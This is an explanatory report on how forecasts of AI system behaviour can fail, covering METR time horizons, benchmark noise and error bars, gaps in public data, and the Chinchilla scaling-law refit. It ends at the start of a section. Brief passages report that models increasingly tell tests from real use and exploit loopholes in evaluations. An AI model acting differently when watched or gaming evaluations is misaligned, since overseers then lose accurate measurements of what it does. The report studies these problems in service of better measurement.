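# Sources of uncertainty in forecasting AI system behaviour from empirical data

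## What is forecast about an AI system, and how can the forecast fail?

A forecast of AI behaviour is an estimate of what a future system will do, or of what a present system will do in conditions not yet observed. Developers use such forecasts to choose how large a model to train and which safeguards to prepare before release, and governments use them in planning. Most forecasters extrapolate by fitting a curve to the past values of a quantity that has changed steadily, then extending it. The method depends on a regularity, meaning a stable relation between something measured now (computing power, the date, a test result) and the behaviour of interest. The forecast can fail because the data give an imprecise or incomplete picture of the regularity, or because the regularity does not hold as far as the forecaster extends it.

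### What forecasters predict

The systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text (including computer code) piece by piece. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still help.

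The forecast target closest to training is loss, a model's average error at predicting the next piece of text. The error for each piece is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what followed. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Averaging over millions of pieces makes the measurement very precise, but few people care about loss for its own sake.

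People care more about task performance, such as whether a system can answer a medical question or repair a program. An evaluation is any procedure that measures what a system can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

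One of the two common ways to keep a longer record is to estimate a latent ability, an unobserved quantity, by fitting a statistical model to many scores. The model also estimates how hard each task is. In the simplest version, a system of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−b))), so it succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty. This allows comparison between systems that took different tests, but it assumes that one number describes each system well enough. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for the same purpose.

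The other is the time horizon, which expresses ability in human working time. METR, an independent evaluation group, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long skilled people need for each of its software tasks. Then, for each AI system, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A system with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it does not necessarily work for ten hours itself.

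Forecasts can also target a system's tendencies, such as how often it deceives users or works around restrictions. The usual measure is a misbehaviour rate, the share of responses that show a defined unwanted behaviour. Tendency can differ from ability, since a model that can lie convincingly may seldom do so. Tendencies also depend on the situation, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A rate measured in a test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour outside tests.

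### What they predict it from

Compute (the amount of calculation a training run uses) is a natural input to a forecast because the developer knows it before the run begins. *AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Its baseline assumption is that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. The report states that this approach can predict performance on a benchmark only if AI systems already show progress on it.

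Outsiders often lack the compute figure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) assembled records for 62 systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 in that sample had a compute estimate. Forecasters therefore often use the release date, which stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, algorithms and spending. The forecaster doesn't need to know which of these drives progress, but gets no warning when one stalls. For forecasting tendencies, the more useful inputs are evaluation results from the same or an earlier model and records of past usage, which show what kinds of request a new model will receive.

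Many of these trends appear on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 8 to 16. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on such a scale. Epoch AI justifies the exponential form by noting that a quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its current value, as with investment. This is a reason to expect a straight line, but it does not guarantee one.

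### Five sources of error

Costa writes a benchmark score as a function of the model's underlying ability, the version of the benchmark, the prompting method, the computing budget and the scoring procedure, plus noise. A forecast that gives a date also needs an exact definition of the target, an axis along which to track progress, and a rule for when a system has crossed the threshold.

Economists have a ready classification of what can then go wrong. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry traced forecast errors to five sources, which a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), lists as structural shifts, model misspecification, shocks, mismeasurement and parameter estimation error. They carry over to AI with little change:

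1. Randomness in the outcome. The system that eventually appears may land above or below the trend because of a lucky training seed (the random choices that differ between two runs of the same recipe) or a delayed release.
2. Measurement noise. The same system would score somewhat differently on a second, equally good measurement, because it solves some tasks only on some attempts and because another sample of tasks would suit it better or worse.
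3. Error in the fitted parameters. With few data points, many lines fit about equally well, so the starting level and slope remain uncertain even when a straight line is the right shape.
4. A wrong functional form. The forecaster draws a straight line where the true relation bends.
5. A trend break. The relation itself changes, for example to a new slope.

Randomness in the outcome, measurement noise and parameter error come from the data, so they would remain even if the forecaster had chosen the right kind of curve and the curve held forever. The scatter of past points around the curve gives a fair idea of their size. It is a poor guide to the two failures of the assumed regularity, which are a wrong form and a trend break, because a curve can pass close to every past point and still predict later ones badly.

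The form of METR's time-horizon curves is doubtful because they assume that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a latent-ability model. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI points to reinforcement learning as a possible break in a trend, because it made extra computation at answering time far more effective and produced sudden gains on several benchmarks. Epoch AI calls such advances inherently hard to predict.

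*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) concludes that in economics, misspecification by itself rarely causes forecast failure, whereas structural breaks do, especially sudden shifts in the average level of a series. This probably applies only partly to AI forecasting. An economist forecasting next year's inflation usually works within the range of past values, where a slightly wrong model is still about right on average. AI forecasters routinely extend a curve to amounts of compute, or levels of ability, beyond any in the data, where two curves that fit the past data similarly can differ widely.

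### Why "chance" and "ignorance" divide the errors differently

Machine-learning researchers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from chance and remains however much we learn, and epistemic, which comes from ignorance and which learning can reduce. This division doesn't match the one between the data and the regularity, because uncertainty in the data can be of either kind. Luck in a training run looks like chance, but error in a fitted slope comes from ignorance, and more data points reduce it. Measurement noise is chance to someone who runs a test once, but someone who can run it a hundred times can largely avoid it.

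The labels also depend on the analyst's model. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. The uncertainty would then count as epistemic. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a disagreement about models with the wrong functional form. If an analyst fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. One school of thought calls this error aleatoric because nothing reduces it within the chosen family of curves, while another rejects that label because a better family would remove the error.

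A trend break can leave uncertainty that more data of the same kind won't reduce, even though it comes from ignorance rather than chance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves formally that such uncertainty exists. Suppose a hidden coin decides every outcome in region B, while all the available data come from region A, where outcomes have nothing to do with that coin. A million more observations from A leave one full bit of uncertainty about B, but a single observation from B removes it. This case is extreme, since any overlap between the regions would provide some information about B, if slowly. Still, a future trend break can be much like it. Hundreds of measurements of older models may reveal almost nothing about the slope after a change in training methods, while a few measurements of newer models may be enough to determine it.

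*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic gives researchers only two concepts when they need several. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask whether an error comes from the data or from the regularity, because the answer determines what evidence would help.

### A worked example

Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 10 hours, horizons double every 4 months, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 160 hours, about four working weeks. In general,

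months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting level).

Going from 10 to 160 hours takes four doublings, so the forecast is 16 months. The table compares how several kinds of error affect that date and the date for a target of 2,560 hours, which is eight doublings away.

| What is true | Months to 160 hours | Months to 2,560 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | 16 | 32 |
| The starting level is 20 hours, or 5 | 12, or 20 | 28, or 36 |
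| The doubling time is 3.5 months, or 4.5 | 14, or 18 | 28, or 36 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | about 14 | about 23 |
| Doublings slow to 7 months after month 8 | 22 | 50 |

An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however far away the target is. A twofold error is one doubling, so it shifts the date by 4 months. An error in the slope adds up with every doubling, so half a month per doubling becomes 2 months at the 160-hour target and 4 months at the 2,560-hour target. The break in the trend causes the largest errors here. The horizon reaches 40 hours by month 8, and each doubling after that takes 3 months longer than forecast, so the forecast date is 6 months too early for 160 hours and 18 months too early for 2,560.

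These sizes are realistic. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been roughly a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) reported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a reason to expect a return to a slower pace, because spending on reinforcement learning cannot keep growing so fast once it makes up a sizable fraction of all compute spending.

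Level errors shift forecast dates by a fixed amount, so even large ones can be tolerable. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures for 80% reliability are too high by about a factor of ten, and that correcting them moves forecast dates by about a year at most. The formula gives a similar answer, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the pace assumed here.

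The cause of a late arrival can't be determined from its date alone. If the horizon reaches 160 hours only in month 22, the trend may have broken, but a true starting level of 5 hours and a doubling time of 4.5 months would also put the arrival at about that time (22.5 months). The arrival may also be hard to observe. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

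### Intervals and the bootstrap

Forecasters express doubt as ranges. A confidence interval gives a range for a fitted quantity, such as a doubling time of 3.5 to 4.5 months. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future observation, such as the measured horizon of next year's best system. It has to be wider, because individual systems scatter around the trend even when the trend is known exactly. Ideally it would also allow for the chance that the model stops holding, as *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) argues, but in practice it seldom does. The statistician Rob Hyndman reports in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) that, for one common family of forecasting models, nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

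METR computes its intervals with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. This measures how much the answer depends on which tasks were in the sample, but not what would happen with a kind of task that the set lacks or after a break in the trend that has not yet occurred.

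In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours. The 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the uncertainty about one existing model was wider than the 15-to-40-hour range Cotra had given for the best system at the end of the year, and contained all of it.

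## How noisy and incomplete are the evaluation data?

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%, but it would probably score a little higher or lower on another 200 questions of the same kind. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

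If a model answers 70% of 200 independent questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. With *p* estimated at 0.7, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging 200 answers divides the variance by 200, giving 0.00105, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.032. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 64% to 76%.

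Published benchmark results rarely came with error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explained how to calculate them using a formula much older than language models. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an imagined, unlimited population, because the aim is to measure a skill rather than performance on one list. NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the listed questions benchmark accuracy and performance on all similar questions generalised accuracy (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026). Some pairs of the 22 models NIST examined may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Forecasters usually need generalised accuracy, which has wider error bars.

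Many developers and researchers still do not report the error in their results. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

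### Questions that come in groups

The calculation above assumes that the 200 questions are independent, but often several questions concern the same passage of text or piece of software. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to miss all the questions about it. If each group has *m* questions and the correlation between answers within a group is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The standard error grows by the square root of this factor, from 3.2 to 6.2 points, and the 200 questions carry as much information as 54 independent ones.

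The effect of grouping on the standard error varies widely between benchmarks. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

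*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on real results. The mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each problem template. When a small model attempted 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the correct score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04, and confining a 40-task test to two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

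A test with few groups of tasks can't provide a good estimate of its own error. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one project and estimated the error by resampling whole projects, none of the intervals contained the correct score, because there was only one project to resample. Borrowing the correlation from earlier results worked much better. With data from ten other systems, Qiu predicted the change in variation for a typical system to within 3%, as long as the test covered at least two projects.

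### Very small tests

The usual interval also relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Benchmarks for the most capable systems are often too small for this, because hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write. MLE-Bench, for example, has 75 machine-learning competitions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with a known true success rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

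The failure is worse when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width and implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval. Both give a lower limit of about 84% here. A forecaster who treats such a result as exactly 100% gives it far too much weight when fitting a curve.

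### Comparing models on the same questions

It is easier to measure the difference between two models than the level of either, provided both answer the same questions. Suppose two models each score about 70% on 200 questions. If they answered separate sets, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 × √2 = 4.6 points. On a shared set, part of the error cancels, because an unusually easy question helps both:

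SE² of the difference = SE² of A + SE² of B − 2 × correlation × SE of A × SE of B.

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.2 points, and the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level falls from about 9 points to 6.4. Miller calculates, using plausible but invented inputs, that even a paired comparison needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

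Running a model several times on each question reduces the error further by averaging out variation in its answers, but the error from the choice of questions remains. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, variation between answers to the same question accounts for two thirds of the variance. Averaging two answers per question therefore removes a third of the total variance, averaging four removes half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

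*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the noise from variation in a model's repeated answers and the noise from the choice of questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the first was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if the analyst treats their results as unrelated. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the relative size of the two kinds of noise may differ for tests of deception or other tendencies.

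Developers sometimes report only the spread between repeated runs as their error bar. This omits the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which are the same in every run. The relative size of these two sources of uncertainty varies even among tests with similar scores. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which the models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but found some questions much harder than others. On the task of judging whether arguments were logically valid, the questions were closer in difficulty and the models answered each one less consistently. Adding runs would therefore help more on the logic task, while adding questions would help more on the table task.

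When every model in a series is tested on the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set of questions mainly shifts the whole trend line up or down and has less effect on its slope. This helps long-range forecasts, because an error in the level affects them less than an error in the slope. The benefit is lost when a new benchmark, or a new version of the old one, replaces the test partway through the series.

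### Noise compared with the differences of interest

A standard error of 3 points matters much more when models differ by 4 points than when they differ by 40. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the noise in scores with the differences between models on 30 benchmarks. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, and noise as the variation in one model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run, both relative to the average score. To check that this measure of noise, which takes little compute, was reasonable, they trained 20 models that differed only in training seed, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between saved versions were generally noisy between seeds too.

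For models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the signal-to-noise ratio was 9.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then compared pairs of datasets, checking how often the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also produced the better model at a larger size. It did so 89% of the time on MMLU but 46% of the time on GSM8K, which is no better than chance. Extrapolations from small models to one with 13 billion parameters also tended to have larger errors on benchmarks with noisier scores. Noise statistically accounted for about 43% of the differences in error between benchmarks.

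Changing the scoring can help as much as adding questions. When Heineman and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong, the signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K rose from 1.2 to 7.0 and the share of correct predictions rose from 46% to 77%. These small models could hardly solve the problems, so right-or-wrong scoring barely distinguished them. A benchmark's ratio therefore applies to a particular range of ability, and a test that is useless for small models may separate large ones well.

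### Errors that more questions do not remove

Some errors push most or all of the answers in one direction. Making the test longer doesn't reduce these errors, and the standard error doesn't include them.

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how much computation it may use while answering, which evaluators often limit by capping the number of tokens (pieces of text) it can read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit to between ten and a thousand times the usual settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, they raised it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores on that benchmark, and on tests of advanced mathematics and command-line work, kept rising well beyond the usual limit, while scores on other benchmarks gained less.

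Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what models can do. A trend in such scores would then be too shallow, because the understatement grows with each generation. Scores at large budgets are also harder to interpret, because in half of the main experiment's runs the software told the model whether each submitted answer was correct and let it try again. Users often can't give that feedback.

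The software around a model, which determines what tools it has and how it submits its work, can matter as much as the budget. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model, using a programming tool, solved over 32% of problems at the first attempt on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the same model solved 11% with Epoch AI's own software. The software may not explain the whole gap, because two organisations ran the tests and other settings may have differed.

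There is less evidence on prompt wording and automated judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. Costa cites findings that the same answers can receive different scores when the judge changes, and that measurements of behaviour shift with question order and earlier conversation, but doesn't say how large either effect is. Wang points out that evaluators can treat prompt format as another source of noise and measure that noise by varying the format. An evaluator who uses only one prompt and one judge cannot detect this variation.

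Faulty questions can be far more common than a benchmark's maintainers believe. Epoch AI initially reported errors in about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems, based on second reviews of a random subsample. Later, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

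The corrections raised scores and left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Faulty questions therefore affect rankings less than they affect forecasts of when models will reach a given score. They also lower the highest possible score. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the maximum on the old version would have been about 58%, and scores levelling off below that would have looked like a slowdown in AI progress. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach of current models by subtracting the problems within reach, and an assumed 10% of faulty ones, from the total. With 42% faulty, the same subtraction leaves no problems in the out-of-reach group.

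Contamination works in the opposite direction. When benchmark questions get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory, which inflates its score. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its questions from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The inflation is likely to be greater for newer models, because the questions have been in circulation for longer, which would make the trend too steep. Bengio and colleagues report that models also increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can raise scores without improving the intended skill.

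### Systems with missing measurements

Costa's audit of public records up to 12 August 2026 covers 27 closed systems, which outsiders can use only through the developer, and 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the closed systems and none of the open ones. Time horizons, which all come from METR, follow almost the reverse pattern, and no open system has one. Seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and all seven are closed.

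| Measurements available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |

These gaps depend on the developer and the period, so they can make the estimated trend wrong, whereas random gaps would only shrink the sample and widen the error around the correct trend. Suppose closed and open systems both gain 10 points a year, with closed systems starting at 50 and open systems staying 8 points behind. After two years, closed systems score 70 and open systems score 62. If closed developers stop publishing after the first measurement, the record runs from 50 (closed) to 62 (open), an apparent gain of 6 points a year instead of 10. Measuring each system more precisely, or adding more open systems at the end, would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong slope.

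The compute data have the same weakness, since none of the closed 2026 systems in the sample has a compute estimate. A relation fitted to the seven complete cases therefore mostly describes older models. If newer training methods produce more ability from the same compute, the fit will miss this break in the trend, and the scatter of the seven points will not reveal it.

### Many results from few sources

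Costa also counted the sources of 71 quantitative results and found that 52 (73.2%) came from a single programme, METR's time-horizon measurements. Costa measures this concentration by summing the squares of the sources' shares. The result, 0.542, is what 1.85 equally large sources would produce, although the record contains 16 sources. As with grouped questions, a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results at once, and averaging them would not reduce the resulting error.

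Models can also form related groups. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Many entries were modified copies of a few original models, so counting each as a separate observation exaggerates the precision of any trend. The contributor's identity explained about 9% of the variation relevant to a model's rank, more than the model's architecture did. Some of that share reflects differences in how contributors train models rather than measurement error.

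Hardy and colleagues then examined how consistently scores rise with model size. They rated the reliability of this slope from 0 to 1, where 1 means the slope is the same in every group of models and benchmarks. For raw scores the reliability was 0.53, which means the slope varied between groups by nearly as much as its average size. For latent ability it was 0.97. The underlying relation may therefore be fairly regular even when it looks unstable in raw benchmark scores.

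### When a benchmark changes version

Measuring a long trend often requires combining results from different versions of a test. Evaluators can link two versions by running the same systems on both and fitting a line from the old scores to the new. A slope of 1 means the new version only shifts the scale. Any other slope means it stretches or compresses the scale, which changes the apparent rate of progress.

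Costa compared seven systems' results on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon test and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that both versions show the same growth rate. If the slope is 1.21, a doubling time of seven months on the old version becomes 5.8 months on the new one with no change in the systems. The interval allows growth to appear anywhere from 2% to 39% faster on the new version. Costa calculates that a comparison with so few shared systems has an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the difference is about 25% or more. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared systems.

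The choice of scale can affect conclusions more than noise does. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the fitted slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. An analyst using percentages would conclude that MMLU-Pro exaggerates differences between models, but would see a roughly constant shift on the logit scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

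Costa's figures come from one author's audit of a selected sample. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed to relate compute to ability, and lists four earlier releases that the sample omits. METR's large share of the results is probably partly due to this choice, since time horizons were central to the planned analysis. The audit also covers only public evidence. Developers know how much compute they used and can test every model they train, so their forecasts need not have the same gaps.

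## How well do scaling laws predict the loss of a larger model?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data or compute. Developers fit the formula to a set of small training runs, then use it to predict the loss of a large run before starting it.

### Fitting the formula

The best-known scaling law is the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed:

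L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. With α at 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21% and leaves the other two unchanged. Training takes roughly 6ND calculations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against data, and the formula gives the split with the lowest predicted loss.

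The forecast takes four steps:

1. Train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and record each one's final loss.
2. Choose starting values for the five constants, and let an optimisation routine adjust them until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the recorded losses. Hoffmann and colleagues measured closeness on a logarithmic scale, with a penalty that gives large misses less weight than squaring would, so that a few odd runs don't dominate.
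3. Repeat from other starting values, because the routine can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. The standard grid has 4,500 starting points. Keep the closest fit.
4. Insert the N and D of the planned model.

### The Chinchilla fit and its replication

In 2022 most of the largest language models, including DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, had been trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to conclude that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. By their estimate, the compute used for Gopher would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

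Only one of the three methods used the formula above, and its results did not quite match those of the other two. It implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. It also gave an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

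The original data were not public, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed them from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Their refit produced clearly different constants:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
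| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the problem arose because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the optimisation routine stopped too early. The same mistake produced the narrow interval, because each refit in the bootstrap stopped close to where it had started and the results hardly varied. Separately, the paper rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

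With the unrounded constants, the two fits look much alike on a chart, but statistical tests strongly favour the refit, and the forecasts differ. For Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142, or about 1.92, and the refitted ones give 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger model, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

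| Model | Original fit | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 | less than 0.001 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |

The fits agree almost perfectly on the small model, which lies inside the range of the data, but diverge beyond that range. The difference of 0.053 for Chinchilla is under 3% of the loss, but this percentage understates its importance because 92% of the loss that the refit predicts is irreducible. According to the refit, reaching a loss of 1.921 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute. The original forecast for the trillion-parameter model, 1.795, is below the refit's irreducible loss, so the refit implies that no amount of compute would reach it.

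By the same arithmetic, a 1% error in a forecast of total loss near Chinchilla's scale is about as large as the change in loss from doubling compute.

### Fits that the data cannot separate

Even after the optimisation routine is fixed, the same data can support very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

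Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. Some would remain even with perfect optimisation. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, that differed by a factor of 75 in compute. It isn't possible to tell from the small runs how much of the loss is irreducible and how much is still falling slowly. These factors are the extremes of the range, but the corresponding differences in loss are smaller. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a factor of 14 in compute corresponds to a difference of about 3% in loss at that scale. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that most methods report only the single best curve, which doesn't show a developer any of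 this uncertainty.

The advice about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens has proved more reliable than the formula's constants. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice still held after a range of deliberate perturbations to the original analysis. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of text, assuming equal exponents, and obtained 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget, almost exactly Chinchilla's values. The original formula had given 40 billion parameters for the same budget. Much of that gap is probably due to the original formula's faulty fit rather than the different text.

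### Forecasts of large runs

Several teams have predicted the loss of a run far larger than any they used for fitting.

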